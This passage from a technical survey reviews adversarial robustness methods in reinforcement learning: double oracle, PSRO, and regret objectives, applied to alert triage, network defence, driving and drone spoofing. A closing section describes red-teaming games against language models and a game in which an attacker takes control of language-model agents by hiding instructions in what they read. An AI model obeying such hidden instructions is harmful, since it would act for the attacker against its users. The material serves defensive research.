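Belaire and colleagues also argue that training against particular attackers leaves an agent exposed to others. As evidence, they report that even random noise cut PA-ATLA's return on HalfCheetah from 6,289 to 3,414. Liu and colleagues report the same return without noise and use the same budget of 0.15, but their return under random noise is 6,215. The two groups may have generated their noise differently. Schott and colleagues' tests at different attack strengths support the argument better.

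### What to ask of a defence

An invented example shows how far apart these aims can be. A robot must use a single policy in every condition, and its returns are:

| | Calm | Strong wind | Hurricane |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Run** | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| **Brace** | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| **Lie down** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Maximising the worst-case reward makes the robot lie down. FARR with λ = 5 excludes the hurricane because no policy earns more than 1 in it, so the robot braces. Minimising regret against the best policy for each condition makes the robot run, because running never earns more than 2 points less than the best policy, while bracing earns 12 points less in calm weather. Belaire and colleagues' regret, taken alone, is lowest for lying down because it earns the same in every condition.

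Training for the plain worst case is right when a real attacker can use its whole budget and the designer is confident that the task remains possible under any attack within that budget. GRAD trains for small errors in a walker's readings, which fit these conditions reasonably well.

The feasible worst case suits a designer who can't draw the limits precisely but can name a return below which the agent has effectively failed. However, it doesn't prepare the agent for conditions below that threshold, even where the agent's choice still matters. For example, a car that can't avoid a collision can still brake, and lying down is still the best response to the hurricane.

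Minimising regret against the best policy for each condition makes sense when conditions vary, most are mild, and a somewhat lower return in the hard ones is acceptable. If the agent also has many episodes and reliable feedback, it can use PROTECTED's approach instead of settling on one policy in advance.

This kind of regret is a poor guide for choosing training levels when the agent lacks the information it needs. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two T-shaped mazes that look identical but have the goal on opposite sides. The agent can only guess which way to go, and because success earns 1 and failure −1, its expected regret is 1. In ordinary mazes the reward is at most 0.9, so regret never exceeds 0.9 even for an agent that can't solve them. An adversary that maximises regret therefore keeps choosing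 the T-shaped mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and the agent may never practise on the ordinary ones.

Beukman and colleagues solve this by fixing the agent's behaviour in the situations that arise in those mazes, then minimising the largest regret over the remaining mazes, and repeating. False readings can create the same difficulty, because they make different true states look alike. A defence that minimises regret against state attacks could therefore spend much of its training on cases where no policy can tell the true states apart.

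## Has the approach worked outside simulated robots?

Security researchers have come closest to using the full method. In 2019, one group used double oracle to train a defender that chooses which security alerts to inspect, and others have since applied the same method to computer networks. Recent work on driving and drones uses the zero-sum game but does not compute an equilibrium over two populations. All the tests ran in simulation or on recorded data.

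### Choosing which alerts to inspect

An intrusion detection system raises an alert whenever network traffic matches a suspicious pattern. Most alerts are false alarms, and analysts have time to check only a few. Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, treat the choice of alerts as a zero-sum game. Each 30-minute period goes as follows:

1. Ordinary users set off false alarms.
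2. The adversary sees every waiting alert, knows the defender's mixed strategy, and launches attacks within a budget.
3. The attacks add alerts of their own.
4. The defender sees only how many alerts of each type are waiting, and decides how many of each to inspect.

An attack succeeds if the defender inspects none of the alerts it raises, and the defender loses more when the attack is more harmful. In the paper's data, the Heartbleed attack raises four alerts of one type, which has about 1,600 false alarms per period, and ten of another, which has about 17,400. A defender that inspects 500 randomly chosen alerts catches the attack 78% of the time if they are of the first type and 25% of the time if they are of the second. But if the defender always concentrates on the first type, the adversary can use attacks that never raise it, so the defender has to randomise.

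This is a true meta-Nash method that uses double oracle with best responses trained by reinforcement learning. Each player starts with one policy that spreads its budget evenly. The defender's network outputs a share of the budget for each alert type, which is much simpler than picking individual alerts. One hidden layer of 16 or 32 units was enough. Each best response took 200,000 training steps, and the loop finished in fewer than 15 rounds.

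The defender can draw a new policy in every period, after the alerts have arrived, so earlier inspections don't reveal the next draw. But the payoffs in the matrix are for policies that stay in force for a whole episode, so the equilibrium's guarantee may not hold exactly when the defender redraws every period.

For the first test, Tong and colleagues ran Suricata, an open-source detection system, on traffic recorded in 2017 from ten desktops and five attacking laptops. They multiplied the false alarms by 100 to imitate a larger network, and kept seven types of attack and seven types of alert. When each defence faced an adversary trained to defeat it, the double-oracle defender did 50% better than one that spread its inspections evenly.

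Following Suricata's priority order was even worse. By the paper's figures, the two top-priority alert types produce about 48,100 false alarms per period, so a defender with 1,000 inspections never reaches the other types. Four of the seven attacks raise no alerts of either top-priority type, so they always succeed.

The second test used about 285,000 credit card transactions, fewer than 500 of them fraudulent. The double-oracle defender's losses were typically at least 25% lower than those of the other methods tested, including two earlier game-theoretic methods, GAIN and RIO. Both plan for one period at a time, although an adversary can adapt over several.

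Tong and colleagues also tested the defender against adversaries it had not prepared for. One spread its budget evenly, and another greedily chose the most damaging attacks. The double-oracle defender still did best on network intrusions. On card fraud, RIO beat the double-oracle defender by 8% to 13% against the greedy adversary, though a better adversary could make RIO's result nearly 18% worse. Misjudging the adversary's budget worsened the defender's results by about 5% on intrusions and less than 10% on fraud.

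None of the rival defenders had learned through ordinary adversarial training, so these margins show the value of planning against an adaptive adversary more than that of storing a population. The game also excludes attacks that raise no alerts, since no inspection policy could catch them.

### Defending a computer network

Besides choosing which alerts to read, a network defender may scan, repair or isolate machines while an intruder moves between them. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* (2019) applies double oracle, with best responses trained by deep Q-learning, to a defender that keeps changing the system so that an intruder's knowledge goes out of date.

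The number of possible actions can make best responses hard to train. A defender that can act on any subset of 30 machines has over a billion options at each step, too many for a standard Q-learning network to list. *CyGym* (2025) therefore changes how PSRO finds a best response. A trained critic estimates how good an action is, and a search improves the action one part at a time while keeping several promising candidates. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) likewise uses approximate best responses in a zero-sum network game, and may stop training each one after a fixed number of steps.

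Once best responses are affordable, filling in the payoff matrix can become the main cost. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, note that each entry takes many runs of a slow simulator. (This is a different Lanier from the one behind FARR.) Their method simulates only some of the entries and trains a model to predict the rest. It usually picks the entry with the highest score

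$$\tilde p_i\,\tilde q_j\,\hat\sigma_{ij},$$

where $\tilde p_i$ and $\tilde q_j$ are rough estimates of how often the equilibrium uses the two policies, and $\hat\sigma_{ij}$ is the model's uncertainty about their payoff. It also picks some entries at random, because the model can't know where it is confidently wrong.

The older guarantee for estimated games says that neither player can gain more than twice the largest error in the matrix by switching policies. Lanier and colleagues replace this with a bound that weights each error by how often the opponent uses the policy concerned. For the defender, the possible gain is at most

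$$2\max_i\sum_j|\Delta_{ij}|\,\hat q_j,$$

where $\Delta_{ij}$ is the error in an entry and $\hat q_j$ is the attacker's probability of using policy j. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1, and the estimates are off by at most 0.02 for the policies the attacker uses, but by as much as 0.4 for one it never uses. The old bound is 0.8 and the new one 0.04. To rule out harm from predicted entries altogether, the program must simulate every policy against each policy that the opponent's equilibrium uses. With 20 policies per player and three in use on each side, that means 111 of the 400 entries.

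In three invented games, the new bounds were four to six times tighter than the old one. On the CyGym simulator, the method found the least exploitable equilibria when the simulation budget was smallest. Predicting the missing payoffs accounted for 62% of its advantage over random sampling, and the scoring rule accounted for the rest.

These equilibria give a weaker guarantee than GRAD's would, for two reasons. First, the definition of exploitability covers only switches to policies already in the populations. Second, the game is not zero-sum, because attacker and defender value the same outcome differently. Low exploitability therefore means that the attacker would gain little by switching, but an attacker that accepted a slightly worse result for itself might do the defender much more harm.

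In *Nash Q-Network for Multi-Agent Cybersecurity Simulation* (2025), Xie, Koh and colleagues use an equilibrium without storing a population. They work in CybORG, a simulator in which a Blue agent defends a computer network against a Red one. A critic takes both players' observations as input and estimates the value of every pair of actions, which gives a small matrix game for each situation. The program solves that game and trains each player's neural network to imitate its side of the solution.

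This method computes an equilibrium for one step at a time, as if both players had all the information given to the critic. In the simulator, each player receives only its own observations, so solving every one-step game exactly would still not guarantee an equilibrium of the whole game. The critic also estimates future rewards under the players' current policies, which may be far from equilibrium.

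The test provides little evidence about robustness. Xie and colleagues trained Blue and Red together, then ran Blue against a single fixed attacker called B-line. Blue's average score was −5,663, with a standard deviation of 4,350. The researchers conclude that their policies outperform a heuristic baseline, but they report no score for one. They also treat a rising count of "successful impacts", about 107 per episode, as evidence that Blue is effective, although they define these impacts as Red's successes. A summary from Dartmouth, where the group works, describes robust behaviour against an adaptive attacker, which the test against B-line could not measure.

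### Driving among hostile traffic

In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), the adversary controls other traffic around a self-driving car. The method, ADV-0, starts from real driving logs and a model that generates plausible paths for other vehicles. The ideal adversary picks a path Y with probability

$$P_{\text{adv}}(Y)\;\propto\;P_{\text{traffic}}(Y)\,\exp\big(-J(\pi,Y)/\tau\big),$$

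where J is the car's return and τ controls how strongly the adversary prefers damaging paths. The rule has the same form as VALT's soft adversary, with ordinary traffic in place of a ball of false readings. It keeps the adversary from relying on manoeuvres that real drivers would almost never make. Because the adversary lowers the car's whole return, it also learns to make the car stall or leave its route, as well as crash.

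ADV-0 alternates between training the two players, much like RARL. The adversary generates several paths, ranks them by how badly the car would do, and learns to favour those where the car would do worse. ADV-0 doesn't store a population or compute a meta-Nash equilibrium.

The paper proves that an idealised version converges to a unique Nash equilibrium of a game that penalises unusual traffic. The proof assumes an exactly optimal adversary and exact improvement of the car's policy, and it lets the adversary choose afresh in every state, whereas ADV-0's adversary commits to a whole path. To save time, ADV-0 estimates the car's return by comparing a candidate path with the car's recent ones. In a check on 12,800 full simulations, this estimate ranked pairs of paths correctly 80% of the time. The car's return averaged 29.9 under attacks chosen with the estimate and 27.6 under attacks chosen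 by full simulation, so the training adversary was somewhat weaker than it could have been.

The table shows how often cars crashed after different kinds of training, averaged over six learning algorithms. CAT and SAGE are other methods of generating dangerous traffic, and ADV-0 did not train against either.

| Training | Logged traffic | CAT's attacks | SAGE's attacks | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
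| Logged traffic only | 20.9% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 32.0% |
| Hand-written attacks | 20.1% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 28.7% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 27.9% |
| ADV-0, path generator fixed | 16.7% | 29.9% | 27.0% | 25.8% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 24.0% |

Cars trained with ADV-0 handled CAT's attacks better than cars trained on those attacks, and they also crashed least in ordinary traffic. But most of the improvement doesn't depend on an adversary that keeps learning. Choosing damaging paths from a fixed generator reduced the average crash rate from 32.0% to 25.8%. Updating the generator lowered it by another 1.8 percentage points, which is less than the typical variation between training runs.

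Another test used rare, dangerous situations from real driving logs, such as vehicles less than 0.4 seconds from colliding. When the other traffic reacted to the car, cars trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63% of cases, compared with 74% for those trained on hand-written attacks, 83% for CAT and 90% for logged traffic alone. Near misses exclude collisions, so this measure alone doesn't show which car was safest. When the traffic didn't react, cars trained on hand-written attacks had a slightly longer average time to collision than those trained with ADV-0 (1.60 seconds against 1.53), but the difference is well within the variation between runs.

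The paper also gives a lower bound on the car's return in real traffic. The bound subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance between the adversary's traffic and the original traffic model. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty is about 140 times the largest possible value multiplied by the square root of that distance. The bound is therefore uninformative unless the adversary hardly changes the traffic.

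### Drones that misread their position

Spoofing sends false satellite navigation signals to a drone, which can make it misjudge its position. In *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, Panda and Guo (2025) prepare for this with five policies. They trained four with Langevin noise in the NR-MDP, the zero-sum game in which an adversary's action blends with the agent's, using adversary weights of 0.1 to 0.4. The fifth is an ordinary policy.

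Panda and Guo use Thompson sampling instead of computing equilibrium weights. The program keeps a probability distribution for each policy's chance of success, draws a number from each distribution, and uses the policy with the highest draw. It discounts old results so that it can adapt when an attack changes. A policy counts as more successful if false readings shift its value estimates less. Measuring that shift also requires the true readings, which are available in a simulator but not to a drone under attack.

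Against gradient-based attacks on the drone's readings, Panda and Guo report a 50% higher average reward than other methods. The gain in conflict-free flights was smaller, at about 5% over adversarial training and 10% over the PR-MDP. Their method also received a higher reward than the others when the drone's position was off by a small random amount. They call the system "antifragile" and claim to prove that its expected reward keeps improving under unfamiliar attacks. That claim can't be right as stated, because expected reward can't rise forever and switching among five policies can do no better than choosing the best one each time.

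Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025), in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, start from one of these zero-sum policies and keep training it. They expose it to false readings of increasing strength, and keep the errors in its critic's predictions distributed much as they were at the previous strength. The finished agent is a single policy. It then faced two kinds of spoofing that had not been part of its training:

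- A constant error in position. The adapted drone reached its destination within 500 steps on 99% to 100% of flights, while the best of the other robust methods managed 20% to 24%.
- A gradual error that makes nearby obstacles seem farther away. Here most drones arrived eventually, but the adapted one needed up to 22% fewer steps than the best robust rival.

The gradual attack is a realistic example of a temporally-coupled attack. It limits the size of the false position, how fast it changes and how fast that change accelerates, because a sudden jump would trigger the drone's own checks.

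The result under the constant error was more worrying for zero-sum training. An undefended drone reached its destination more often than several of the robust ones, including those trained in the NR-MDP, which almost always failed. The NR-MDP drones had trained against interference with their actions, but this test gave them false readings. The success rate also counts only arrivals, not collisions. Panda and colleagues chose which version of their drone to test after evaluating how well it avoided other traffic. If that evaluation included spoofing, they had already used similar attacks to choose the drone.

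### Language models as players

An attack on a language model can be almost any text, which makes the adversary's options much harder to describe. In 2023, Ma and colleagues proposed the Red Teaming Game, in which attacking models hold conversations with a defending model. Their solver is closely related to PSRO because it looks for a Nash equilibrium through a meta-game.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) replaces the population with one model that plays both attacker and defender. Another model judges the results, and both roles improve together. Defenders trained this way did better on safety tests than defenders trained against a fixed attacker. The paper's theoretical guarantee of safe replies applies only if training reaches an equilibrium, which nobody can check over all possible texts.

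Lanier and colleagues again use a stored population, this time in a game where the computers on a network are themselves language-model agents. An attacker can take control of an agent by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. Both players have incomplete information, and the game is again not zero-sum. The method for choosing which payoffs to simulate was especially useful here, because its scoring rule cut the number of simulations needed to a quarter. This reduces the computation needed to find an equilibrium, but it doesn't show how well the resulting defence would stop a new attacker.

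### What the cases share

The studies that tested a finished defender differ in how much of the population method they used:

| Defender | Stored policies | How training or use weights them | Unfamiliar opponents in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert inspection (Tong and colleagues) | Both players | Meta-Nash equilibrium | Two simple attack rules |
| Network defence (Xie and colleagues) | None | Equilibrium of each one-step game | One fixed attacker |
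| Driving (ADV-0) | None | Latest adversary only | Three other attack methods and rare real events |
| Drone switching (Panda and Guo) | Agent only | Thompson sampling | Gradient attacks and small position errors |
| Drone adaptation (Panda and colleagues) | None | Attacks of rising strength | Constant and gradual spoofing |

The population method worked best where someone could list the adversary's options. Tong and colleagues had seven attacks with known costs and alerts in one case, and three kinds of fraud in another. A driving adversary has too many possible paths to list, so ADV-0 relies on a traffic model to identify the plausible ones. For text, no comparable list or model of plausible attacks exists.

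Being able to find best responses with little compute mattered just as much. The alert defender's small networks let double oracle run until neither player found a worthwhile improvement, but there was no such guarantee in GRAD's robot experiments. The network studies had to redesign the best-response step and then use less simulation as well.

The broadest tests against unfamiliar attackers come from driving and drones, where the defenders did not use a meta-Nash equilibrium. Tong and colleagues did train a new adversary against their finished mixture, but they used the same algorithm that had produced the stored adversaries. An attacker trained differently might find weaknesses that this one missed, as SAC attackers found weaknesses in a walker that had withstood PPO attackers.
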